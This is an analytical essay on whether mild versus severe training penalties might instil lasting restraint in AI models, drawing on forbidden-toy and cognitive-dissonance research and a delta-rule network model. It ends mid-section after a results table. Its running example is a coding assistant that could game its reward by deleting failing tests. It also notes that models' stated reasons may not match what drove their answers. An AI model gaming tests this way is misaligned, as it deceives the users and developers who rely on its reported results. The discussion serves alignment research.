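# Does gradient-based training have a counterpart to self-attribution under weak pressure?

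## The forbidden-toy experiments and the objection about gradient descent

Social psychologists use the term "insufficient justification" for a reported effect in which people who comply under weak outside pressure change their attitude more than people who comply under strong pressure. In a well-known demonstration with preschool children and five toys, children who left an attractive toy alone after a mild warning often liked it less afterwards, while none did after a harsh warning. The usual explanation is self-attribution, which means inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour when no outside cause seems to explain it. On this account, the mild warning was hardly enough to explain why the child obeyed, so the child concludes that the toy wasn't very appealing.

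Companies that build AI language models train them partly by penalizing outputs they don't want. This raises the question of whether a light penalty would similarly leave a more lasting restraint than a heavy one. One objection is that it could not, because gradient descent, the procedure that changes a model during training, involves no self-explanation. This objection is probably partly right, but it depends on a claim about children, a claim about an algorithm and a loose use of the word "pressure", each of which needs checking separately.

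### How the experiment works

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) studied 22 children at the Harvard Preschool, 11 girls and 11 boys, all close to four years old. The experimenter had played with the children at the school for several weeks beforehand, so the threat came from an adult they knew well.

The experimenter began by showing the child five toys: a battery-powered tank, a steam shovel, a set of plastic gears, a fire engine, and some dishes and pans. In a "question game", he put two toys at a time on a table and asked which one the child would rather play with, until he had covered all ten pairs. This gave a ranking from 1 (most liked) to 5. He then put the second-ranked toy on the table, spread the others on the floor, and said he had to leave for a few minutes. The child could play with anything except the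 toy on the table. Aronson and Carlsmith picked the second-ranked toy because it was attractive enough that children who left it alone were giving up something they wanted, and because its rank could later rise by one place or fall by up to three.

The experimenter then made one of two threats. In the mild version he said that he "would be annoyed" if the child played with the toy. In the severe version he said that he would be very angry, would pack up all his toys and leave for good, and would think the child just a baby. The severe threat added the loss of the toys, the loss of a playmate and an insult, so the two threats differed in more than strength. He then left the room and watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes. When he came back, he let the child play briefly with all the toys, including the forbidden one, and ran the question game again to measure the change in the forbidden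 toy's rank.

In Aronson and Carlsmith's original experiment, each child received both the mild and the severe threat, about 45 days apart on average, and half received the mild threat first. A textbook account, BCcampus' *changing attitudes by changing behavior*, instead describes half of the children as hearing the mild threat and half the severe one. The table gives the counts that Aronson and Carlsmith report, including a control condition and a delayed measure.

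| Condition | Children | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked the toy less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat, same session | 22 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat, same session | 22 | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, experimenter takes the toy away | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Mild threat, about 45 days later | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Severe threat, about 45 days later | 11 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The difference between the effects of the two threats in the same session is large for such a small study. Aronson and Carlsmith put the probability of a difference like this arising by chance at under 0.003.

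Under severe threat, 14 of the 22 children ranked the toy higher afterwards. Aronson and Carlsmith doubted that the threat had made it more desirable. They suspected that the experimenter might have drawn attention to the toy, or that the children might have grown bored with the other four. Several weeks later they brought back half of the children, chosen at random, and repeated the procedure without any threat. The experimenter picked up the second-ranked toy and took it with him. Seven of the 11 children then ranked it higher, the same share as under severe threat. The severe threat therefore had no visible effect on the children's liking for the toy, while the mild threat counteracted a general tendency for that liking to increase.

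The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. When children returned for their second session about 45 days later, they ranked the toys before hearing the new threat. Five of the 11 who had first received the mild threat now ranked the forbidden toy lower, compared with two of the 11 who had first received the severe one. The difference is in the predicted direction but is not statistically significant. Aronson and Carlsmith did not expect much more from a single mild threat, "a tiny fraction of a child's life", and thought that a more or less permanent change would require consistently mild threats over a long period.

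Their study also measured liking, and a child who likes a toy less may still play with it. Jonathan Freedman measured play itself in *Long-Term Behavioral Effects of Cognitive Dissonance* (1965). He gave boys a mild or a severe threat about an attractive toy. Weeks later, with the threat no longer in force, he gave them another chance to play with it. The boys who had obeyed under the mild threat played with it less often than those who had obeyed under the severe one. This result matters most for any comparison with AI because it concerns internalisation, in which a behaviour persists after the pressure that first produced it is gone. Psychologists still dispute what explains such findings and how well they replicate.

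### Why it matters that everyone obeyed

No child in Aronson and Carlsmith's study played with the forbidden toy during the ten minutes alone with it, under either threat. One or two touched it.

Insufficient justification is a claim about people who comply, so experimenters can test it cleanly only if nearly every child complies in both conditions. If the mild threat had stopped only half of the children, that half would probably have included more of those who already didn't much care for the toy. Their low rankings afterwards would then reflect who was left in the group rather than the threat's effect. The mild threat must be too weak to give the child a sufficient reason for complying but strong enough to stop the child from playing with the toy, so the finding doesn't support the idea that gentler threats are always better.

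Full obedience also means that the experimenter never punished anyone. The two conditions differed only in what he said would happen.

Studies that used rewards in place of threats add a further restriction. People in these studies argue for a position they don't hold in return for a small or a large payment, and in the classic results the small payment changes their attitude more. Reinforcement theory, the dominant account at the time, would have predicted the reverse, according to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an overview from a network of open-science researchers. *Decision freedom as a determinant of the role of incentive magnitude* found both patterns in its two experiments. A low incentive changed attitudes more only when people were still free to refuse after learning exactly what the incentive was. When they learned of it after committing themselves, the higher incentive changed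 attitudes more, as reinforcement theory predicts. So the person has to know about the pressure, and be able to refuse, before acting.

### What training does to a model

A language model is an artificial neural network. Voinea (2013), in *Computational Modeling and Simulation of Attitude Change*, describes networks of this general kind as many simple units, or nodes, that pass activation to one another along connections. Each node sums the activation it receives, and a number on each connection, called a weight, controls how much gets through. A large language model has billions of weights. Text goes in as numbers, activation passes through the network, and a probability comes out for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights store what the model has learned from training.

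A prompt is the text someone gives the model on a particular occasion. It changes the model's behavior on that occasion but not its weights.

Training changes the weights, and to do that it needs a measure of how badly the model is doing. This measure, the loss, is a single number. When the task is to predict text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

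new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

If a weight is 0.40, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.38. The procedure updates all the weights this way at once, and repeats the update over many batches of examples.

Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training after the main training is done, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the training signal comes from a score instead of a correct text to imitate. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

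A penalty is an amount subtracted from that score. Suppose a coding assistant earns 1 point when a program passes all its tests. It could earn the point dishonestly by deleting the tests that fail, so the developers subtract 0.5 points whenever it does this in one training run, and 5 points in another. In the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, the score multiplies the update, so a bigger penalty pushes the weights harder away from the output that incurred it. The penalty size is used only to calculate the update. Unless someone writes it into the prompt, it is not part of the model's input, and the instructions and tasks in the two runs can be identical.

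### Why the analogy is tempting

Aronson and Carlsmith begin by noting that a ruler, a parent or a psychologist can easily get compliance with a big reward or a severe punishment, but must keep rewarding or punishing to maintain it. Getting the person to dislike the act would be far more efficient. They end by hoping that the result extends beyond toys and that mild threats might help children form a system of values. For instance, a parent who threatened mildly over aggression might end up with a less aggressive child. In support, they cite earlier studies in which severe punishment for aggression went together with more aggressive children. That is a correlation, and aggressive children may well provoke harsher punishment.

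An AI developer has much the same problem as the parent. Penalties apply only during training, but the developer wants the restraint to hold after release, when people use the model in situations that nobody scored. If mild correction produces lasting restraint in children, perhaps mild training penalties would do the same in AI systems, while heavy ones would teach a model only to avoid the situations where it was penalized. This is a guess by analogy, and an experiment on 22 four-year-olds can't show what happens in a neural network. One could test the guess by training two models until they comply equally often, one with a small penalty and one with a large penalty, and then comparing them on tasks unlike those used in training.

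### The objection as an argument

The objector thinks the test would be a waste of time. Set out in steps, the reasoning goes:

1. The human effect needs an agent that explains its own behaviour.
2. Gradient descent contains no step in which anything explains behaviour.
3. Therefore penalty size in training has no comparable effect.

The standard theories support the claim about people. BCcampus describes self-perception, in which people use their own behaviour as a guide to what they think and feel. Aronson and Carlsmith prefer cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. A child who gives up an attractive toy because of a mild warning lacks a good reason for doing so, and supplies one by deciding the toy is less appealing. In both theories, the child has to explain its own behaviour, and a weak threat matters because it doesn't fully explain that behaviour. Without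 this need for an explanation, it is hard to see how a weaker threat could have more effect than a stronger one.

The claim about gradient descent looks even safer. The update rule multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from the model's parameters. No part of the rule infers why the model produced an output, or gives the model's inclinations less credit for the output because a large penalty could explain it.

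The conclusion still doesn't follow without further support. One problem is the assumption that the effect needs an inner explainer. Even if people do explain their own behavior in these experiments, the effect may not depend on it. Simpler learning might produce the same pattern, and psychologists have tried to build models in which it does. Voinea reviews several neural-network models of cognitive dissonance. One of them, as Read and Monroe note, is a network by Van Overwalle and Jordens (2002) that learns by the delta rule, a simple form of gradient descent that adjusts each weight in proportion to the error in the network's prediction. If a network like that reproduces the children's results, the objector can no longer claim that the effect requires an inner explainer.

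The absence of self-attribution doesn't rule out a comparable effect. Penalty size might influence what a model learns by some other route, and the outcome might resemble the human one or be the opposite. The formula for a single update doesn't settle this, because the outcome depends on many thousands of updates on particular data.

The claim about gradient descent is also about the rule that changes the model, while the conclusion is about the trained model. A calculator can divide even though its circuits contain no step called "long division". A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people give reasons for what they do, and it can produce such reasons itself. Whether this matters depends on the kind of pressure.

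### Three meanings of "pressure"

By pressure, the objector usually means the size of the penalty, 0.5 or 5 in the coding example. The comparison with the children is weakest here, and not only because the model doesn't explain its behavior to itself. The children heard the threat before they acted, but the penalty is applied after the model has produced its output, and a model that reads only its prompt never learns of it. If the experiments on decision freedom are any guide, even people show the reinforcement pattern when they learn of the incentive too late to refuse. The children also obeyed from the start, so the threatened punishment never had to happen, whereas a training penalty affects the weights only when the model produces the forbidden output. A model that behaved like the children and never deleted a test would receive identical updates in the 0.5 run and the 5 run. The objector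 therefore has a good case against the analogy if pressure means penalty size, though how penalty size affects models that do misbehave at first remains an open question.

Pressure can also take the form of words in the prompt. The developers might write "please leave the tests alone" in one training run, and in another warn the model that they will shut it down if it touches them. This stated pressure is much closer to what the experimenter did at the Harvard Preschool, because it comes before the act and the model reads it. It also enters training differently, because each update adjusts the probability of an output given the preceding text, which now differs between the runs. A model may learn to leave the tests alone when the threat is present, and learn less about leaving them alone when it is absent. This can happen without the model or gradient descent explaining anything, so an objector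 who wants to rule out an effect of stated pressure needs another argument.

Finally, many current models write a reasoning trace before giving their answer, and the trace can include a reason for what the model does. Our coding assistant might write that it will keep the tests because it would lose points for deleting them, or because deleting them would hide a fault from the user. Both traces can lead to the same action and earn the same reward. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the update acts on the words of the trace as well as on the answer, so a good score makes the stated reason more probable along with the action. This at least resembles an agent accounting for its own behaviour, but inspecting the update rule would not reveal it, because it is in the text the model produces. The resemblance may be superficial, since a model can write a reason that has little to do with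 what drove its answer.

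## Whether the human effect depends on self-explanation

The objection to the analogy assumes that a weak threat changes a child's attitude only because the child has to make sense of its own obedience. If that is false, the lack of any such process in gradient descent hardly weakens the analogy.

"Making sense of its own obedience" could mean two things, though. The child might consciously reason that it left the tank alone when nobody really made it, so it can't have wanted the tank much. Or a process outside awareness might adjust how much the child likes the tank to fit what the child did and how much pressure it was under. Evidence against conscious reasoning wouldn't rule out the unconscious process. Psychologists have looked for related effects in people who can't remember what they did and in animals that can't reason in words, and most of what they found bears on the conscious version.

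### What the two theories ask of a child

Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In his best-known experiment, which he ran with Merrill Carlsmith two years later, students spent an hour on tedious tasks and then told someone else that the tasks were interesting. Students who were paid $1 for this later rated the tasks more favourably than students who were paid $20. Festinger argued that saying the tasks were interesting conflicted with having been bored. On his account, the $20 gave students a good enough reason to have said it. Those paid $1 had no such reason and couldn't take back their words, so they changed their opinion of the tasks.

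*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) lays out the steps in dissonance theory. Acting against an attitude produces arousal, which grows into discomfort. Motivated reasoning starts to change the attitude only after the person notices the discomfort and traces it to the act. A person who had forgotten the act could not make that connection.

Daryl Bem proposed in 1965 that psychologists could explain the effect without the discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people judge their own attitudes as an onlooker would. An onlooker who sees a child pass up a toy after a mild warning will suppose that the child doesn't much want it. After a severe warning the onlooker can't tell, because the threat would have stopped almost anyone. Psychologists call it discounting when people give one cause less credit for a behaviour because another sufficient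 cause is present. In Bem's account, the child reasons about itself in the same way.

So dissonance requires an agent that can feel discomfort and wants to relieve it. Self-perception requires neither, but it does require a record of the behaviour, an estimate of the outside pressure and a rule for combining them. None of these obviously rules out a machine. Neither theory strictly requires the child to put anything into words. Many dissonance researchers nevertheless assumed that conscious thought was involved, and few had tested this. Lieberman and colleagues document the assumption with quotations from four decades of work.

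### Lepper's second temptation

Self-attribution predicts a wider effect than a mere change in liking does. A child who concludes only that the tank is dull should treat the tank differently, while one who concludes that they are the sort of child who does as they are asked should also behave differently in situations that don't involve it.

Mark Lepper tested this in *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973). Second-grade children first resisted an attractive toy under a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later they played a game for a different experimenter, in which they could win a prize only by misreporting their scores. The children who had obeyed under the mild threat cheated less than those under the severe one. Lepper interpreted this to mean that children who resist with little outside reason come to see themselves as honest or good at resisting temptation,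 while severely threatened children learn only that they give in to threats.

This is the human result that an AI developer would most like to copy, because the restraint carried over to a new adult, a new task and a different kind of wrongdoing. A loss of interest in the toy also can't easily explain it, since the toy played no part in the game. But a child's honesty doesn't show what the child thinks of itself. A severely threatened child might have learned that adults attach threats to the rules they care about. Because the second experimenter made no threat, the child may have thought the rule about scores didn't matter. This explanation requires only that the child learned which situations are dangerous, without any change in self-image.

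### Children and monkeys choosing between equals

Most of the work on less sophisticated learners uses a choice instead of a threat. In the "free-choice" design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Dissonance theory explains the lower rating as a way to reduce the conflict between liking an item and having given it up. These studies don't forbid anything, so they are relevant to the forbidden-toy result only if the same process produces both effects.

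Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, adapted the design for subjects who can't fill in a questionnaire. Thirty children aged four rated stickers by matching them to a row of six faces, from no smile to a big smile, until the experimenter had found sets of three that the child rated equally (A, B and C). Half of the children chose between A and B, and then between the sticker they had rejected and C. The experimenter gave the other children A or B at random, and they then chose between the remaining sticker and C. Children who had made the first choice themselves chose C 63.0% of the time, compared with 47.2%, about chance, for those who had been given a sticker.

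Six capuchin monkeys did much the same with M&M's of different colours. The experimenters timed how quickly each monkey fetched each colour and grouped the colours it seemed to like equally. In the no-choice condition, they closed one of two openings so the monkey could reach only one sweet. The monkeys took C in 60.0% of trials after choosing for themselves and in 38.3% after having no choice.

Egan and colleagues thought that either the process is simpler, or four-year-olds and capuchins have richer inner lives, than many psychologists had supposed. The first option would weaken the objector's case.

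There is a statistical problem with the stickers, however. The economist M. Keith Chen pointed out that putting three stickers with the same face doesn't make a child like them equally. Schmidt, in *Statistical Evaluation of an Experimental Design Examining Cognitive Dissonance*, traces the trouble to exactly this assumption. Suppose that the child has slight, stable preferences too fine for a six-face scale, and that every order is equally likely. The child picks A over B. Three orders are compatible with that:

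- A, then B, then C
- A, then C, then B
- C, then A, then B

In two of the three rankings consistent with the child's first choice, the child likes C better than B, the rejected sticker. A child whose preferences never change will therefore choose C over B two times in three, or 67% of the time. The children chose C 63.0% of the time. When the experimenter hands over a sticker at random, the leftover is as likely to be better than C as worse, so the expected figure is 50%. In that condition, the children chose C 47.2% of the time. Both results are close to what we would expect if choosing had no effect on the children's preferences.

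The monkey results don't fit this explanation as neatly. Egan and colleagues made C the colour that the monkey had been slowest to fetch, which should have made the monkey less likely to choose it. In each monkey's first no-choice session, the experimenter handed over the colour that the monkey had earlier picked, so the leftover was the same one it had rejected. If their preferences were fixed, the monkeys should have chosen similarly in both sessions, but they chose differently. Part of that difference comes from the no-choice condition, where the monkeys significantly preferred the sweet they hadn't been able to reach. Egan and colleagues suspected that the monkeys thought the experimenter was keeping the better one for herself. The study is thin evidence for dissonance in monkeys, because it used six animals and its control condition had an effect of its own.

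### People who can't remember choosing

People with anterograde amnesia have lost most of their ability to form new conscious memories. They can follow a conversation but forget it once they are distracted. Lieberman and colleagues saw that such patients offer a strong test, because both theories seem to require people to remember what they did.

Twelve patients and 12 people of similar age ranked 15 small art prints from most to least liked. They then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained those they had ranked 6th and 12th. The experimenter hid this choice among five others about unfamiliar prints. After a few minutes of naming cities as a distraction, the participants ranked the 15 prints again, then tried to say which prints they had chosen.

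The patients moved the chosen prints up by an average of 1.13 places and the rejected ones down by 1.20, a spread of 2.33. For the people without amnesia the spread was 1.98, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In a second set of prints, where nobody had chosen anything, the rankings barely shifted. But on the memory test, the people without amnesia correctly sorted 91% of the critical prints they recognised into chosen and rejected. The patients correctly sorted 44% of those they recognised, where guessing would give 50%.

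The patients seemed to have changed their minds because of a choice they no longer remembered making. But they might have explained the choice to themselves when they made it, then forgotten both the choice and the explanation. Lieberman and colleagues raised this possibility and ran a second experiment with 32 Harvard undergraduates, half of whom had to count low-pitched tones while choosing and re-ranking. Counting reduced the share of critical prints they could later pick out from 67% to 35%, but the spread was nearly the same, at 1.35 with counting and 1.32 without. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the process is relatively automatic, though it might need some minimal attention.

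Chen's objection applies here too. Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen extended it to the free-choice design in general in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), and *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* lists the amnesia and monkey experiments among the studies the objection covers. A single ranking is a rough measure of how much someone likes a print. Choosing the 6th-and-12th pair is some evidence that a person likes those prints more than the ranking suggested, and a second ranking will tend to reflect that. The comparison set doesn't remove the problem, because no choice in that set revealed participants' preferences. Worse, the artefact requires no memory. If it produced the whole spread, patients with amnesia and everyone else would show the spread equally, and so would people counting tones, as Lieberman and colleagues found.

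Researchers disagree about how far the objection reaches. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically wrong as stated, although a restricted version holds. They also noted that the spread appears in "blind" designs, where people choose without seeing the options and so can't reveal a preference. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2009) presented evidence from such a design with young children and capuchins in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*. The objection still applies to the original sticker experiment, because the arithmetic about A, B and C doesn't depend on the proof. But these findings suggest that choosing can change preferences, though by less than the older studies implied.

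Two further findings favour the objector. In experiments on "choice blindness", the experimenter presents people with an option they turned down as if they had picked it, and many don't notice. Johansson (2013) used this method to show that choices can affect later preferences. If people come to prefer what they wrongly believe they chose, their belief about their own behaviour is changing their preferences, much as Bem would expect. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* contradicts the amnesia result, reporting that preferences changed only for items that people correctly remembered choosing or rejecting.

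The amnesia experiment does not settle whether rationalising needs memory, though it is often treated as showing that it doesn't. An artefact would produce the same result in both groups, and a later study contradicts that result.

### Rats, pigeons and hard work

In *Deterrents and Reinforcements: The Psychology of Insufficient Reward* (1962), Douglas Lawrence and Festinger applied the theory to rats. They wanted to explain patterns of extinction, the fading of a learned behaviour once the reward stops. Rats that have found food at the end of a runway on only some runs generally keep running for longer after the food stops than rats that found it every time. Lawrence and Festinger proposed that a rat that keeps running for too little reward comes to find something else attractive about the place.

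This pattern is closer to insufficient justification than anything in the choice studies, since a weaker outside incentive leaves a more persistent behaviour. However, it concerns reward, and the rats' behaviour has a simpler explanation. The first empty run is new to a rat that has always found food, but a rat used to empty runs has little evidence that anything has changed, and it has often found food after an empty run. This explanation requires memory and learning, but nothing we would call self-attribution.

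Other animal studies vary effort, on the reasoning that an animal should value something more after working hard for it if it needs to justify the work. Egan and colleagues review this literature and find it mixed. Lewis (1964) reported that rats which had pulled harder against a weight ran faster to collect their food pellet, but they may have run faster because the pulling left them more aroused. Armus (2001) gave rats one food after a lot of work and another after a little, and they showed no preference between the two.

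In experiments by Thomas Zentall and his colleagues, pigeons preferred signals and feeding places that had followed more pecking. Zentall attributes this preference to contrast, not to pigeons justifying their labour. On his account, pecking many times is unpleasant, so the food that follows is a bigger improvement than the same food after a single peck. With made-up numbers, if many pecks put the bird at −3, a single peck at −1, and food at +5, the improvement is 8 after many pecks and 6 after one. The bird comes to prefer the signal or place associated with the larger improvement. Friedrich and Zentall suggested that contrast might also be the simpler explanation of effort justification in people.

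Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf then reported six failed attempts to reproduce the basic result (*Failure to Replicate the "Work Ethic" Effect in Pigeons*, 2007). Their birds mostly showed no preference between what followed hard work and what followed easy work. In the last experiment, the birds were clearly slower to start the high-effort trials, so they seemed to mind the work, but they didn't value the outcome any more for it.

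Even if the pigeon effect is real, it applies poorly to threats. In Aronson and Carlsmith's experiment, the forbidden toy's ranking rose after a severe threat just as often as it did in the control session, where there was no threat. This leaves no effect of the severe threat to explain by contrast, as one might by supposing that the threat made the later permission to play a greater relief and so made the toy seem better.

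### Does the human effect replicate?

Whatever its cause, the human effect is less certain to be substantial than textbooks suggest.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran by far the largest test in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). "Induced compliance" means getting people to act against their own attitude, as Festinger and Carlsmith did with their bored students. Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse, since an order gives people an outside reason to comply and a polite request doesn't. Vaidis and colleagues built on a 1983 experiment in which Croyle and Cooper, with ten people in each condition, found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is extremely large for social psychology.

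The replication recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most places the subject was a rise in tuition fees, which students dislike. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that they could decline. The experimenter told a second group to write arguments for it. A third group, also free to decline, suggested other topics for university committees to look into. Most of the students had given their opinion of the policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

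| Condition | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change since the survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to decline | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, free to decline | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made people feel freer but did not change their attitudes. Support afterwards differed by −0.03 standard deviations between the students who were free to decline and those under instruction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Earlier meta-analyses had put the effect of induced compliance at 0.51 or 0.81. Excluding the students who had ignored the essay instructions did not change this result, and the results varied little between laboratories, some of which had found the effect in the past.

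Students who argued for the policy ended up supporting it about a quarter of a standard deviation more than students who wrote about something else. Vaidis and colleagues noted that this fits Festinger's original emphasis on inconsistency, and that the students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted. But among students who freely chose to argue for the policy, those who felt more uncomfortable supported it less, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which discomfort drives the change. A more mundane explanation is that people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them persuasive.

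The results are also a problem for self-perception theory. Vaidis and colleagues argue against it by citing the discomfort, which the theory doesn't predict. That argument is weak, since people can feel uncomfortable and also draw conclusions from their behaviour. The lack of an effect of choice is a bigger problem. If people discounted their own behaviour when an outside cause explained it, the students who wrote on instruction should have shifted their attitudes less than the others, but they shifted just as much.

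Defenders of the older findings can reasonably point out that this experiment did not test threats. An experimenter who tells a student to write an essay applies much less pressure than one who tells a four-year-old that he will lose his toys and his playmate, and even the students under instruction felt moderately free. In *When Replication Fails*, their reply to commentaries, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) nevertheless extend the criticism to dissonance research more broadly. They find underpowered studies and little open science across the field, and they have substantial concerns about whether induced compliance is reliable at all.

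No team seems to have tested the forbidden-toy experiment in a comparable way. Freedman and Lepper both found results in the same direction, using measures that matter more than a toy's rank, which is some evidence for the effect. But these studies are small, date from roughly the same decade, and predate preregistration, and the literature around them has the weaknesses that Sleegers and colleagues describe. The effect on children may well be real, but neither its existence nor its size is settled.

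A weak human effect would weaken both sides' arguments. Someone who wants AI developers to use light penalties because mild threats work on children would lose the main reason to expect a similar effect in training. The objection that gradient descent has no self-explanation would also lose force, because it relies on a contrast with people. If people barely show the effect, their capacity for self-explanation evidently does little to produce it, so the lack of that capacity in an update rule predicts very little. Penalty size might still not matter in training, but the objector would have to show that from how training works.

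But if the effect is real, the objector's premise is still neither proven nor disproven. The results from patients, monkeys and pigeons don't show that insufficient justification can occur without self-explanation, because each is undermined by an artefact, a failed replication or a different mechanism. Nor has anyone shown that the effect requires self-explanation. Bem's version needs little more than a rule for discounting, which a learner could follow without understanding itself.

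## A simple error-correcting network that reproduces the effect

In 2002 two psychologists in Brussels, Frank Van Overwalle and Karen Jordens, published a small artificial network that comes close to this description. The network has no representation of itself, but in their simulations weak outside pressure changes its attitude more than strong pressure does. It learns by the delta rule, a form of gradient descent, so gradient descent can produce the children's pattern under at least some conditions, contrary to the claim that it can't.

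### The delta rule

The delta rule suits a learner that predicts an outcome from cues. Each cue has an activation, usually 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and a weight. To get the prediction, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The error is the actual outcome minus the prediction, and every weight then changes by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × error × activation of the cue

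The weights of the cues that were present go up if the outcome is larger than predicted and down if it is smaller. An absent cue has an activation of 0, so its weight stays the same.

To see that this is gradient descent, take half the squared error as the loss:

loss = ½ × (outcome − prediction)²

Raising a weight by a tiny amount raises the prediction by that amount times the cue's activation, so the slope of the loss for that weight is −(error × activation). Gradient descent subtracts the step size times this slope, which changes the weight by step size × error × activation, so the two rules are identical.

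All the cues that are present share a single error. If one cue already predicts the outcome well, that error is small, so a second cue that appears alongside it gains hardly any weight, however reliably it goes with the outcome. Psychologists call this cue competition. In animal conditioning, for example, a rat that has learned that a noise predicts a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise. Neumann's review of Van Overwalle's book *Social Connectionism* describes the cues as competing for a limited amount of connection strength, with the strongest tending to block the others.

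From the outside, cue competition looks very much like discounting, but the delta rule gets there by subtraction.

### Two threatened learners

When the rule is applied to the forbidden toy, the outcome is 1 if the child leaves the toy alone. The toy is a cue with an activation of 1 and a starting weight of 0, so at first seeing it does nothing to make the child abstain. The threat is a second cue, with an activation of 1 if severe and 0.2 if mild. Its starting weight is 0.9 because the child has learned from earlier threats that it usually obeys them. The child obeys under either threat, so the outcome is 1 in both cases.

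| | Severe threat | Mild threat |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the threat cue | 1 | 0.2 |
| Prediction before learning | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Error | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Toy's weight after one update (learning rate 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Toy's weight when the error reaches zero | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Threat's weight when the error reaches zero | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Under the severe threat, both cues have an activation of 1, so they split the error of 0.10 equally. Under the mild threat, the error is much larger, and each update changes the toy's weight five times as much as the threat's weight. The toy's final weight is (1 − 0.9x) ÷ (1 + x²), where x is the threat's activation.

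With the threat removed and only the toy present, each learner's prediction equals the toy's weight, which is 0.79 for the mildly threatened learner and 0.05 for the other. If a learner abstains whenever its prediction is above 0.5, only the mildly threatened one still abstains.

The example, like the human experiments, depends on the child obeying. If the child plays with the toy despite the mild threat, the outcome is 0, the error is −0.18, and the toy's weight ends at about −0.17, so the child becomes slightly less likely to abstain. The formula gives the toy its largest weight, 1, when there is no threat, but only if the child still leaves the toy alone.

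### The published model

*Cognitive Dissonance and Affect* (Jordens and Van Overwalle, 2005) describes the 2002 network. Its inputs are possible causes of what a person does: the object of the attitude, such as a toy or an essay topic, and outside pressures, such as a threat, a payment or an order. It has two outputs, one for behaviour and one for affect, meaning how good or bad the person feels. In this model, dissonance is the network's error, and the attitude is the average of the two weights that run from the object to the outputs.

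In the coding for the essay-writing experiment on decision freedom, the low payment has an activation of 0.2 and the high payment 1, the same values as the threats in the example above. In a simplified version of the simulation, the network first goes through 60 invented trials that stand in for a person's earlier experience. In 20 of them the topic appears alone and the person doesn't write. In the other 40 the person writes because of a payment, an order or both.

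After these trials, the weights to the "writing" output are 0.30 from the topic and 0.57 from the payment. For someone who is free to refuse, the network predicts writing at 0.30 + (0.2 × 0.57) = 0.41 for the low payment and 0.87 for the high one. The person writes in both cases, so the errors are 0.59 and 0.13, and a single trial raises the topic's weight about four and a half times as much after the low payment.

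Van Overwalle and Jordens also simulated Freedman's forbidden-toy experiment, using the toy and the threat as inputs. According to Voinea, the simulated attitude changed under the mild threat but little or not at all under the severe one. This matches the direction of Freedman's result, though matching only the direction is a fairly easy test to pass.

Cue competition also handles another feature of Freedman's experiment well. The experimenter stayed in the room with some of the children and left the others alone. Matsumoto (2012), in *Connectionist Model Accounting for Retardation of Cognitive-Dissonance Reduction Caused by Attention-Focus Switching*, notes that the mild threat had the greater effect only when the experimenter left. In the worked example, a watching adult would be a third cue. If that cue has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.8, the prediction under a mild threat rises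 from 0.18 to 0.98, which leaves almost no error, so the toy cue gains almost no weight. A dissonance theorist would explain the same result by saying that the adult's presence gave the child a good enough reason to obey.

### The prediction about mood

Among people who had no choice about writing, the high payment changed attitudes more. The network can reproduce this reversal, but only if it uses the affect output. Being ordered to write adds 0.48 to the predicted writing. With a high payment, the prediction rises to 1.35, above the actual value of 1, so behaviour alone would lower the topic's weight. To reproduce the reversal, the modellers set affect at −1 for people ordered to write for little money and at 0 for those ordered to write for a lot. They reasoned that being forced and badly paid is unpleasant, and that the bad feeling cancels the effect of having written the essay.

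This at least gave them a prediction to test. If bad feeling reduces attitude change, cheering people up should increase it. Dissonance theory suggests the opposite, because in that theory discomfort drives the change.

Jordens and Van Overwalle ran the test on 91 Belgian students who strongly opposed abolishing their university's credit system. The students expected €2.50 for taking part, but then learned they would get either €0.25 or €10, and wrote an essay in favour of abolition. Some students in the no-choice groups also received false intelligence test results, which were good for those paid €0.25 and bad for those paid €10. The table shows how far the students moved towards abolition on a 15-point scale.

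| Condition | €0.25 | €10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| No choice | 0.20 | 1.50 |
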